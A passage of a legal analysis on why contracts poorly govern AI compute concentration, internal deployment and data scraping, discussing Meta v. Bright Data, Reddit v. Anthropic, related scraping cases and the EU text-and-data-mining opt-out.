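# The limits of contracts in governing AI computing power, internal use and data scraping

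## What contracts can bind, and what public rules add

Companies that build or supply artificial intelligence (AI) control much of what others do with it through private agreements. A chip maker's supply agreement determines who receives its processors. A licence is an owner's permission to use something, such as a program or a database, on stated conditions. Terms of service are the contract that a website or an AI provider asks its users to accept. Governments influence the same companies through statutes, permits and their own large purchases. Private agreements settle nearly all everyday questions, such as whether a customer may resell a program, but they are poorly suited to governing computing power, internal use and data scraping.

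Compute concentration means that a few companies or countries own or control most of the advanced chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. "Compute" refers both to this hardware and to the amount of calculation it performs. In training, a developer produces a model by adjusting it repeatedly against large amounts of data. The size of a training run is usually given in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If three firms own nearly every data centre large enough to train a leading model, a start-up has to rent from one of them. Each rental contract may be perfectly fair on its own, but concentration is a property of all the contracts taken together.

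Internal deployment is the use of an AI system for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases it. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models, though each law sets its own threshold) might finish a model in March, use it to write the company's own software, and not sell access to it until the autumn. Until then the model has no customers, so no customer terms apply to it.

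Scraping is the automated copying of large amounts of material from websites. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2025) describes it as a widely used way to gather training data and notes that it has no universally accepted definition. A company might, for example, copy ten million posts from a public forum overnight and sell the file. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, raises a similar problem, since a rival can send a model millions of questions and train its own on the answers. How far an AI provider can enforce its terms against distillation is a separate dispute.

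### Five conditions for control by agreement

An agreement controls what somebody does only when five things hold at once:

- Assent: the actor agreed to it.
- Leverage: the other side has a right or an access that it can withhold.
- Detection: somebody can see a breach.
- Remedy: the consequence of a breach is large enough to matter.
- Motive: some party wants the harm prevented, and wants it enough to pay for preventing it.

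A claim for breach of contract in California has four elements, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024): a contract, the claimant's own performance (or an excuse for not performing), a breach by the other side, and resulting damage. These elements do not include leverage or motive, which determine whether anyone agrees to the term in the first place and whether anyone later sues to enforce it.

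A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, a rule lawyers call privity. *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (Easterbrook, 1996), a US appeals court opinion, drew this distinction in a dispute over data. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold the discs to consumers for about $150, under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and resold the listings online. The court held him to the licence because the program had shown him the terms and would not let him continue until he accepted them, and he could have returned the discs for a refund.

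Somebody who found the same discs in the street, Easterbrook added, would owe ProCD nothing under the licence, because with contracts "strangers may do as they please". Copyright works differently. It is a right against the world, and it would limit the finder's copying of ProCD's program even without any agreement. (Copyright can also get in a contract's way: under the US doctrine of copyright preemption, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims, including some contract claims, that protect equivalent rights. The doctrine comes up in Reddit's lawsuit against the AI developer Anthropic.)

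Some legal systems have loosened privity, mostly to give outsiders rights rather than duties. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, for example, lets an outsider enforce a contract term made for the outsider's benefit, but it does not let the parties impose a duty on the outsider.

### One forum, four companies

Suppose hobbyists discuss home repairs on a forum that anyone can read without an account. Its terms of service forbid automated copying and resale. A scraper copies the whole site, a reseller buys the copy and packages it with others, and an AI developer buys the package to train a model. How much of this can the forum's owner stop by contract?

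The facts of the *Bright Data* case are close to these. Bright Data, an Israeli company, scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages and sold both the data and scraping tools. Meta, which owns both sites, sued in January 2023 for breach of its terms.

Whether Meta's terms bound Bright Data depended on whether it scraped while logged in. Bright Data had Facebook and Instagram accounts, which it used for advertising, and it conceded that the terms applied to it while it held them. But the US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the terms did not cover scraping while logged off. Visitors without an account do not see the terms until they start to sign up. A 2009 version of the Facebook terms claimed to bind anyone who used the site, registered or not, but Meta had since removed that clause. The court also found that Bright Data's old accounts did not subject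 it to a permanent ban on scraping. On Meta's reading, a person who opened an account for a few minutes and then deleted it would have been banned for life from scraping that everyone else remained free to do.

This result depends partly on how Meta drafted its terms. A forum that showed every visitor its terms and made them click to accept before reading any posts would have a case closer to ProCD, and might well win.

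The forum's owner has little leverage because the pages are open and the hobbyists who wrote the posts will usually hold the copyright. Moving everything behind a login would give the owner both leverage and users' assent to its terms, but the forum would lose the readers who arrive from search engines.

Scraping is hard to detect. Meta limits how often a visitor can load pages, sets tests to confirm that visitors are human, and runs machine-learning tools that look for automated accounts. Bright Data sells a network that routes a customer's requests through other people's devices, and a tool to get around blocking. Courthouse News quoted Judge Edward Chen as saying that Meta, despite having its own computer infrastructure and extensive discovery (the pre-trial exchange of evidence), had not shown that Bright Data took and sold non-public data. That may be because Bright Data never did so,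 which is what the court found on the record before it. But a forum with two engineers would have had little chance of finding out either way.

A site owner can quickly close the offender's account, but this does not affect a scraper that works without logging in. The owner can also seek damages, which is slower and requires it to prove its own loss. That loss may be small if anyone could read the copied posts, even when the copy is worth a great deal to the developer. Neither remedy by itself removes the data from a trained model.

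The owner's motive is the condition people most easily overlook. The owner may want a fee more than an end to the copying. If the developer offers enough, the owner sells, and the contract then authorises the copying. The hobbyists have no say in that negotiation. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) noted that many people who produce such data may not realise it is valuable, and that companies have no incentive to let them license it.

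The reseller and the developer are even further removed from the contract. The court reasoned that because Meta's terms did not bar logged-off scraping, they did not bar selling the scraped data either, a point Bright Data (2024) repeated in its press release. Logging in would bring the scraper under the terms, but not the companies that get the data from it.

| Company | Agreement with the forum's owner | What the owner can do by contract |
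|---|---|---|
| Scraper, logged off | Probably none, unless the site makes every visitor accept its terms | Probably nothing; it can try to block the traffic |
| Scraper, logged in | The terms of service | Close the account; sue, if it can prove the copying and a loss |
| Reseller | None; it dealt only with the scraper | Nothing |
| AI developer | None; it dealt only with the reseller | Nothing, unless the developer also wants a licence or an account |

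The companies downstream have contracts with each other, which may include a promise that the seller collected the data lawfully. The forum's owner is not a party to those contracts and ordinarily cannot enforce them. US law leaves a narrow way around privity, a claim called tortious interference, which lets a claimant sue an outsider for causing someone else to break a contract. Meta had also made this claim, but according to the trade site Signal Census (2026), it dropped the claim a month after the ruling and gave up its right to appeal.

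Contracts fail to solve the other two problems for different reasons. When a cloud company buys most of a chip maker's output for years ahead, both sides have agreed to the terms, each can withhold something the other wants, each will notice a missed delivery, and the sums at stake are large. But neither has a motive to limit the deal, because both gain from it and the firms left without chips are not parties to it.

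A developer that uses its own model has no other party to contract with over that use. It can write an internal policy but waive it when it becomes inconvenient. An investor, insurer or cloud supplier could in principle demand a contract term about internal use, but it would need a way to check what happens inside the company, and it would often be acting against its own interest in the developer's success.

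### The case for private tools

Contracts still have advantages over legislation, and the most obvious is speed. A developer can attach conditions to a model on the day it is released. By contrast, Contractor and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission, which did not sue Facebook until December 2020 over conduct that included its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014.

Contracts can also bind companies across borders without a treaty. The Israeli company Bright Data accepted that Meta's terms bound it as an account holder. Companies in different countries can also adopt the same wording. The OECD recommends standard contract terms for data scraping as an optional starting point, with versions for uses ranging from non-profit research to commercial products. It has also suggested including such terms in international codes of conduct, which could increase their effect.

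In a 2022 paper, Contractor and colleagues advocated behavioural-use licences, a private tool aimed at AI in particular. Such a licence lets others use a model, code or data on condition that they do not put it to specified uses, whereas an ordinary software licence mostly governs copying and payment. Contractor and colleagues based their sample clauses on the known weaknesses of real systems. One clause barred the use of an image-recognition model in law enforcement, security or surveillance because it performed badly in poor light. Another barred the use of a weather model for forecasts outside the north-eastern United States, where its training data came from. Anyone who passes the model on must also pass on the restrictions.

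Such a licence can be stronger than terms of service alone, because the owner may be able to sue for both breach of contract and infringement of an intellectual property right such as copyright. The owner can bring an infringement claim even against people who never agreed to the terms. Contractor and colleagues also expected much of the effect to come without lawsuits, since large companies' lawyers check the licences of the software their staff use and avoid risky ones.

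How easily a breach of contract can be detected varies a great deal with the product. An independent developer who publishes a model for download can hardly take a large corporation to court, but a company that runs the model on its own servers can cut a customer off. Contracts therefore work best for firms that already control access, and only if those firms choose to use them.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go much further and argue that AI safety should rely heavily on contract law. They think calls to rely on legislation alone overlook how much of ordinary economic life contracts already govern. They focus on AI agents, which act without a person approving each action. Security software can confine an agent to the resources its operator permits, but it enforces rules that the operator alone has written. When two companies' agents deal with each other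 and something goes wrong, contract has to determine who bears the loss.

They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company and attaching contracts that software can read. A program would check each act against those contracts before the agent carried it out. If the responsible company withdrew an agent's authority, other companies' systems would refuse to deal with it. If it worked, this would help a good deal with detection and remedy. However, the authors designed the system they are arguing for, and they list empirical validation among the open questions.

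Privity is a limit here too. Blycha and colleagues accept that legislation determines whether a withdrawal of authority counts as notice to people outside the contracts, and they want governments to provide for the registry. Inside a single company, their main instrument is a mandate that the responsible company executes for its own agent, which is not a party to it. That may be good management, but it gives outsiders no power to insist on it.

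### Five kinds of public rule

A public authority can enforce the law without having signed a contract. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), an employee had agreed to take disputes to private arbitration, and the company argued that this agreement also kept the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, out of court. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument. According to the State Bar of Michigan, it did so because the agency was not a party to the agreement and a statute gave it the power to sue.

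California is using this kind of public authority against OpenAI, and it did not need a customer contract to give it the right to sue. Blycha and colleagues report that the state sued on 16 November 2026 over OpenAI's development and testing of highly capable models, alleging that the company lacked adequate safeguards and had misled the public about safety.

Public rules have conditions of their own, and these differ by instrument.

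An export control requires government permission, called an export licence, before anyone sends listed goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users. It binds the seller regardless of the sales contract. US controls can also apply after the first export, so a foreign buyer who ships a listed chip to a third country may need permission too. Because export controls depend on transfers of listed items, officials have to describe each item precisely and need some way to learn where it ended up. Renting out a chip over the internet is a hard case because the chip does not move.

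Reporting duties require a company to disclose specified facts, such as its risk assessments or safety incidents, to an authority or the public. They bind every company above a threshold the legislature sets, for example in revenue or training FLOP, so they can cover a model that has no customers. The information changes nothing unless the law clearly defines what triggers a report, someone (an auditor, an inspector, an employee with legal protection) can catch a false or missing one, and the authority has the further power to act on what it learns.

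A procurement rule is a condition the state sets on what it buys and from whom. It is the closest of these instruments to a private contract, because a company can avoid it by not selling to the state, and the condition usually becomes a clause in an agreement. But an individual official usually cannot negotiate it away, and main contractors often have to impose it on suppliers that never dealt with the government. It works if the state buys enough that losing its business would hurt a company, and if the state can buy from another seller when a company refuses.

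Competition law forbids agreements that restrict competition and the abuse of market power, and it lets authorities challenge mergers. It matters for compute because an authority can act against a deal even when every party is happy with it and has no motive to challenge it. The burden of proof is heavy, however. The authority has to define a market and show power and harm within it, which commonly takes years. Competition concerns can also count against private control of data. In *Bright Data*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California repeated an appeals court's warning that "information monopolies" could result if platforms decide freely who may collect public data that they do not own.

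Data protection law governs how information about identifiable people is handled. In the European Union it binds whoever decides why and how to process the data, with or without a contract, and it extends to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. If the posts on the repair forum identify their writers, the scraper, the reseller and the developer could each have duties of their own. EU law still protects personal data that has been posted publicly, although many US state privacy laws exempt publicly available information. Data protection law does not apply where the data identify nobody, as with a scraped set of boiler manuals. Even where it applies, a regulator may be unable to collect a fine from a company with no office, staff or bank account in its territory.

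## Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic over scraping

Reddit, a discussion platform with more than 100 million daily users, resembles the repair forum on a much larger scale. Anyone can read most of it without an account, its users write nearly all of the content, and AI developers want that content for training. On 4 June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in San Francisco Superior Court for scraping posts and training on them. The complaint does not allege copyright infringement, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Reddit v. Anthropic Complaint (PDF)* (2025) noted the next day. Reddit could hardly have alleged it for most of its content, because users keep the copyright in what they write and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence. Reddit relied instead on state law, and mainly on its terms of service, called the User Agreement.

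### What Reddit alleges

The User Agreement forbids scraping and commercial use without Reddit's written consent. Companies can buy a licence to the data, as Google and OpenAI have done but Anthropic has not. According to Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), licensees must use its Compliance API, a software connection that notifies them when a user deletes a post so that they can delete their copy.

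Reddit's best evidence of copying is a research paper that Anthropic published in December 2021. Anthropic's staff had trained models to judge which of two comment threads was better, using readers' upvotes as the measure, and named more than fifty subreddits (Reddit's topic communities) as having the best data. This is good evidence that Anthropic used Reddit comments, but not that it broke a contract. Researchers at the time often took Reddit comments from archives compiled by other people, which they could do without visiting Reddit or accepting its terms.

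In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had kept its crawler off Reddit since mid-May, but Reddit claims that its logs record more than 100,000 further visits by Anthropic's bots in the months that followed. Reddit also quotes output from Claude stating that the model's training data included Reddit posts. This is weak evidence, since a model has no reliable record of its own training. Anthropic disputes the claims and told Reuters, in a statement that PYMNTS repeated, that it would defend itself "vigorously".

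Reddit made five claims under California law:

- Breach of contract: Anthropic accepted the User Agreement by using the site, then broke it by scraping and by using the posts commercially.
- Unjust enrichment, as an alternative to the contract claim: Anthropic took for nothing what its competitors pay for.
- Trespass to chattels, which means interfering with somebody's movable property: the bots used up capacity on Reddit's servers.
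- Tortious interference with contract: Anthropic made it harder for Reddit to keep its promises to users about privacy and deletion.
- Unfair competition, under a state statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices: among other things, Anthropic said it had stopped scraping when it had not.

Reddit wants damages, Anthropic's profits from the data and a court order against further use of it, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

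The trespass claim looks weak on the facts. California's Supreme Court ruled in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that an electronic message is not a trespass unless it damages a computer system or impairs how the system works. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy objected in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic's Scraping to Create Generative AI Models (Guest Blog Post)* (2025) that Reddit alleges only "diminished" capacity, without estimating how much. Even if each of Reddit's 100 million daily users loaded only one page, the 100,000 visits in the logs would equal a thousandth of one day's traffic. Anthropic's earlier scraping, if it happened, may have been far heavier.

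McCarthy thought the interference claim was Reddit's strongest because it concerns privacy, not copying. However, Reddit promises its users that it will impose safeguards on the companies it licenses, and it never licensed Anthropic. Reddit will therefore have to explain which promise Anthropic prevented it from keeping. It answers partly that Anthropic refused to sign a licence, but companies normally have no duty to sign one.

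### Removal to federal court and section 301

On 3 July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, a step called removal. A defendant can do this only if the case could have been filed in federal court. Both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, so Anthropic could not rely on the rule that lets federal courts hear disputes between parties from different states. It needed a question of federal law, and it argued that Reddit's claims were in substance copyright claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reported that Anthropic made this argument about the contract, enrichment and interference claims and part of the unfair competition claim. Anthropic conceded that copyright law did not displace the trespass claim. Mediation on 1 August failed, and Reddit then asked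 the federal judge to send the case back to state court.

Copyright preemption is ordinarily a defence that defeats a state-law claim. A state judge can decide it, so it is not grounds for removal, which means moving the case to federal court. For that, Anthropic needed "complete" preemption, which is much rarer. It applies when federal law has taken over a field so thoroughly that a state claim counts as a federal one from the start. Reddit noted that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has never decided whether the Copyright Act has this effect. District judges in the region have used the test for the ordinary defence to decide removal as well.

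That test comes from section 301 of the Copyright Act, which displaces a state-law claim if two things are true:

1. The material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as text, pictures or software.
2. The state-law right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, which include copying, adapting, distributing and publicly displaying a work.

On the second point, judges look for an "extra element", something the claimant must prove that changes the nature of the case. Suppose the repair forum banned sending more than one request a second. A claim for breaking that rule would survive, because someone could break it without copying anything. A claim based on a rule that only banned copying posts would probably fail, because the rule repeats what copyright law already provides. A ban on scraping falls between the two, because scraping involves both accessing a site and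 copying it.

At a hearing on 24 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson pressed Anthropic's lawyer on his view that scraping is equivalent to copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit's Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026). Anthropic had maintained in an earlier filing that there was "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*.

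Judge Thompson returned the case to San Francisco in a 12-page order signed on 28 March and entered on 30 March. She agreed with Anthropic that Reddit's content is the kind of work copyright covers, but found an extra element in every claim. The table is based on *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb.

| Claim | What the judge found beyond copying |
|---|---|
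| Breach of contract | Limits on how visitors may access the site, and a ban on conduct that impairs its infrastructure |
| Unjust enrichment | Bypassing of technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels | Bypassing of technical safeguards |
| Tortious interference | Reddit's obligations to protect its users' privacy |
| Unfair competition | The trespass and the interference; an unfair advantage from misappropriated content; a false claim to obey robots.txt, a file in which a site tells bots where they may not go |

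Some of these elements are more convincing than others. An obligation to protect users' privacy is different from a right to stop copying. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) reported that Judge Thompson concluded that the interference claim was not a copyright claim in disguise. The enrichment claim is closer to a copyright claim because, by Reddit's own account, the copied text enriched Anthropic.

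A federal judge in Manhattan reached the opposite conclusion on that point four months later, in Reddit's case against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reported that the judge dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because both were essentially complaints about copying, and getting around a technical barrier did not change that. The two rulings are not strictly in conflict. The New York claims arose under that state's common law, and Anthropic faced a harder procedural task, since a company that moves a case to federal court must overcome any doubt about whether it belongs there. Together, though, the rulings leave Reddit with less support for those two claims than the California order alone suggests.

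### What the remand order left open

The remand order settles only which court hears the case, although some of its wording suggests more. Judge Thompson wrote that the two companies are "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement" and that Reddit had shown that Anthropic knowingly disrupted its relations with users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, explained that those statements rest on the allegations in the complaint. Anthropic's lawyer made the same point at the hearing, where he called Reddit's contract theory "an allegation of a bargain", but he agreed with the judge that the User Agreement allows bots on the site and prohibits scraping. According to Rijo, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits by late September 2026.

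The San Francisco court still has to decide whether there was a contract. Under the User Agreement, anyone who accesses the site accepts it. Meta lost the *Bright Data* case partly because it had removed a similar clause from its terms, so Reddit has the stronger wording, though it is not obviously better able to show that Anthropic agreed to its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor who runs the blog that published McCarthy's post, looked for the User Agreement on Reddit's front page two days after the filing. He found the link, at the bottom of a side column, only by searching the page for the words. Lawyers call this a "browsewrap", and Goldman thought that enforcing this one would "completely blow up" the law of online contracts as it stood.

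McCarthy agreed that under California law the contract claim should fail, because Reddit had not shown that Anthropic knew or should have known of the terms. He noted that courts in other states have sometimes been stricter with sophisticated businesses, particularly those that use similar terms themselves, as Anthropic does.

Goldman listed several arguments that Reddit could add:

- Anthropic employees may have opened Reddit accounts and accepted the terms then.
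- Anthropic's bots may have followed the link, as its agents.
- Anthropic may have kept taking data after it knew the conditions. A federal appeals court accepted an argument of this kind in *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), where the defendant had seen the terms after every one of its many daily queries.

The argument from knowledge seems most promising for visits after mid-2024, because by then Reddit's chief executive had complained publicly and Anthropic had replied. It would help Reddit little with anything Anthropic copied in 2021. Reddit's evidence of notice is therefore strongest for a period when the copying was modest, as far as its logs show.

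Anthropic can also raise preemption again, this time as an ordinary defence. Federal law generally bars appeals against remand orders of this kind, so a higher federal court is unlikely to review Judge Thompson's reasoning before the state court considers that defence. The San Francisco judge may well find the reasoning persuasive, but rulings by California's appeal courts carry more authority there. One of those courts held in *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002) that copyright law preempts a promise that merely duplicates copyright.

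Other appeal courts differ on this. Reddit cited six federal circuits in support of contract claims, including the Seventh, which decided *ProCD*. The Sixth is more cautious about promises not to copy. The Second Circuit ruled in 2022 that the lyrics site Genius could not use its terms of service to stop Google from displaying lyrics copied from the site. AI companies have an interest on both sides, because they also rely on terms of service when rivals copy their models' outputs.

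### Other US scraping cases

Site owners used to rely on computer-access law. LinkedIn invoked the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, against hiQ Labs, a start-up that scraped public profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. The Ninth Circuit doubted that the statute applied, because a visitor probably does not need "authorization" to read a page that is open to everybody. It upheld an order that kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ while the case went on. But hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, and in 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had breached that contract. The parties settled the following month, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

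The most serious threat to Reddit's case is *X v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, claimed that Bright Data, the scraping company that Meta also sued, had broken X's terms by copying and selling public posts. The federal judge, William Alsup, dismissed the claims. He relied on conflict preemption, which displaces state law that would frustrate Congress's aims, rather than on section 301's test. X held only a non-exclusive licence to its users' posts, yet it wanted to decide who else could copy them. The judge reasoned that if X succeeded, it would entrench "its own private copyright system", as quoted in Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024).

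Reddit is in much the same position as X, because its users own their posts and it wants a say in who copies them. When Anthropic cited the X ruling, Reddit answered mainly that conflict preemption can never justify moving a case to federal court. That is a good reason to send a case back to state court, but it does not show that the X ruling was wrong. Reddit's better answer is probably the one Judge Thompson adopted (see the table above), that its terms protect servers and privacy as well as text. How much this helps will depend on how much of its case Reddit can prove without mentioning copying.

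Reddit has had more success against companies with which it has no contract. SerpApi collects snippets of Reddit posts indirectly, by scraping Google's search results. To do so, it gets past SearchGuard, a Google system that uses puzzles and hidden tests to block bots. Perplexity allegedly used SerpApi's tool to collect those snippets for its answers. Reddit sued both companies under section 1201 of the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. At the end of July 2026, the Manhattan judge allowed most of that claim to proceed.

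As Loeb & Loeb describe it, the judge's reasoning favors platforms. The statute lets "any person injured" sue, so Reddit did not have to own the copyright in every post. A barrier can control access even if it lets humans through, just as a door with facial recognition opens for residents but not for strangers. Reddit's claim failed under a related provision about measures that protect copyright owners' rights, because SearchGuard controls who reaches the text, not what they do with it afterwards.

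Google sued SerpApi in California over the same system, SearchGuard. A judge dismissed the claims in July 2026, though Google may file an amended complaint. Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*. Reddit had avoided this problem by describing the specific protections that its agreement with Google requires.

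Copyright owners can use both the anti-circumvention law and copyright itself. In October 2026 a California federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by YouTube creators who accuse ByteDance, TikTok's owner, of scraping millions of videos to train its video generators. The judge found that the creators had plausibly alleged both harm and the bypassing of at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. Like the New York ruling, this decision did not determine whether the allegations were true.

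These statutory claims solve the problem of privity, since section 1201 binds SerpApi and Perplexity without their agreement. But they apply only where a site has put up a technical barrier and the material behind it is copyrighted. Reddit could perhaps have added such a claim against Anthropic, which it accuses of bypassing safeguards, but a federal claim would have allowed Anthropic to have the case heard in federal court, as it wanted.

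### Why fair use is no defence to breach of contract

AI developers usually defend training as fair use, a rule of US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market, and results vary. In 2025, Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its downloading of pirated copies for a permanent library was not.

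By statute, a fair use is "not an infringement of copyright". But in a contract case the claimant has to prove that the defendant broke a promise, not that they infringed copyright, and people often promise not to do things the law would otherwise allow. A consultant who signs a confidentiality agreement cannot escape it by arguing that quoting three lines of a report would have been fair use. Zeidenberg lost in *ProCD* even though the court treated the telephone listings he copied as free for anyone to copy under copyright law.

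Reddit compared scraping to stealing books from a shop, which it said raises a different question from whether a company may train on books it acquired lawfully. The comparison makes Reddit's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a shop loses a stolen book, while Reddit still has all its posts and shows them to the public for free.

Fair use can still matter indirectly, through preemption. One objection to X's terms was that they would have let X forbid copying that Congress chose to permit, and Anthropic could argue the same about Reddit's terms. But it would have to persuade the judge that enforcing the contract undermines copyright law, which is harder than showing that its own use was fair.

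### What Reddit could win

Lost licence fees would probably be the largest part of any damages. Reddit's benchmark is the data licensing deals it had signed by the time of its 2024 share prospectus, worth $203 million in total over terms of two to three years. The New York judge accepted a similar theory of loss at the pleading stage, that SerpApi's tool removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence from Reddit.

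The cost of serving Anthropic's bots is clearly separate from copyright, but it is small, judging by the figures in Reddit's logs. Reddit could claim far more in lost licence fees, but a fee for permission to copy text looks very much like a copyright royalty. The more of its damages Reddit bases on lost fees, the easier it becomes for Anthropic to argue that the case is really about copying.

Authors who own their copyrights have an easier time because, if they registered their works promptly, they can claim damages set by statute without proving what they lost. Contract law has no equivalent. The threat of statutory damages helps explain why Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over pirated books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*.

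An order against future scraping would change little if Anthropic has already stopped, as it says it has. An order to delete stored copies would matter more, because a developer can reuse an old dataset each time it trains a new model. Neither order would affect existing models. No reliable method can find and reverse the changes that one user's posts made to a model during training, so the developer would have to retrain the model without those posts to remove their effect.

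A court might in theory order Anthropic to withdraw a model, but that would be an extraordinary remedy for breach of a website's terms, particularly when Reddit's posts were a small part of the training data and Reddit was willing to sell them. In 2021, however, a public regulator, the US Federal Trade Commission, required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from the pictures of users it had misled. The Commission used its power to stop deceptive practices and did not need to show that Everalbum owed anyone a licence fee.

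The same limit affects Reddit's privacy argument. Reddit's Compliance API can prompt Google or OpenAI to remove a deleted post from a dataset, but if either company had already trained a model on the post, the notice would not undo that training. A licence from Reddit would therefore have protected users better than scraping does, but not completely.

### Paid data deals and competition

A likely good outcome for Reddit is that Anthropic buys a licence. Such deals are now common. Reddit has agreements with Google and OpenAI, and in 2024 News Corp signed a deal with OpenAI that *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported could be worth more than $250 million over five years.

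The main objection is that these deals favour rich developers, because a licence fee is largely a fixed cost. Suppose one platform charges $60 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.3% of it on the licence, while a start-up that had raised $50 million could not afford it. A general-purpose model also needs data from many platforms. Goldman described OpenAI as a real party in interest in Reddit's lawsuit because OpenAI pays Reddit and so needs its rivals to bear the same cost. He also doubted that Reddit was defending its users on principle, since it does not object to other companies profiting from their posts as long as it gets a share.

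Mike Masnick, the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, complained more broadly in *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) that companies were closing off the open web and charging for access. He later argued on Techdirt that barriers aimed at AI companies also block everyone else, and that Google built its business on the scraping it now objects to. The worry about barriers is fair for researchers, archivists and small search engines, which use the same techniques as AI developers but have no comparable budget.

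One argument for charging AI companies is that somebody has to pay for the sources they use. Reddit pays delivery networks according to the volume of data they serve, so bots add to its costs and bring no advertising revenue. If people get their answers from a chatbot, fewer of them visit the site, and eventually fewer may write the posts that the next model would learn from. Licences can also set conditions, such as removing posts that users have deleted, that a scraper ignores. These are good reasons for payment in general, but they are less persuasive as reasons for paying Reddit alone, because the people who wrote the posts have no automatic share in the fee.

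The harm the deals do to competition depends on their terms. A non-exclusive licence at a price linked to a developer's revenue would exclude few firms. Reddit could charge start-ups less, much as ProCD charged consumers less than businesses. But it doesn't have to, and neither side of a large deal has much reason to insist on it. A competition authority could intervene if a platform with real market power sold access to one developer and refused the rest.

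A defeat for Reddit would not necessarily help small developers either, because Reddit could respond by putting more of its posts behind a login. Newcomers would then have to pay for access to posts that earlier developers had already copied from the open site.

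## Europe's opt-out from data mining

Reddit can win its contract claim only if Anthropic agreed to its terms. A publisher in the European Union often doesn't need to prove such an agreement. A 2019 EU copyright directive (a law that each member state must write into its national law) lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining unless the owner has objected. The directive defines this mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to find patterns, trends and similar information. An owner's objection, called a reservation of rights, applies even to developers that never saw the site's terms, so the owner doesn't need a contract with them.

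Three of the directive's articles matter most:

- Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions copy works for scientific research. Owners cannot opt out of it.
- Article 4 lets anyone copy works for mining, including commercial mining, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right.
- Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable. It does not protect Article 4, so a contract can still forbid commercial mining.

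A university can therefore mine a journal archive it subscribes to even if the subscription contract forbids mining. US law has no such provision, so judges have to rely on copyright preemption, as in Reddit's case.

The directive creates exceptions to rights, so it does little for people mining data that no right protects. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), a Dutch price-comparison company had ticked a box accepting Ryanair's terms, which banned automated extraction of flight data for commercial purposes. PR Aviation argued that the ban was void because EU database law guarantees users some freedoms that a contract cannot remove. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this guarantee covers only databases that the law protects. The Dutch courts had treated Ryanair's data as unprotected, so the airline could restrict its use by contract, as far as national law allowed.

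An owner with no intellectual property right can therefore impose stricter terms than an owner who has one. The same reasoning probably applies to the 2019 directive. If so, a university may ignore a contractual ban on mining a newspaper archive but must obey one it accepted for an unprotected list of boiler prices.

### What counts as machine-readable

Article 4 requires owners to reserve their rights "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means if the work is online. Germany's stricter version recognises an online reservation only if it is machine-readable. The photographer Robert Kneschke is challenging LAION, a German non-profit, under that rule. LAION publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that developers can use to train image generators.

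LAION started with an American list of image addresses and descriptions, according to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded the images and used software to discard those that matched their descriptions poorly. It then published the addresses and descriptions of the rest, but not the images themselves. One of the downloaded images was a preview of a Kneschke photograph from a stock photo agency's website, which banned access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

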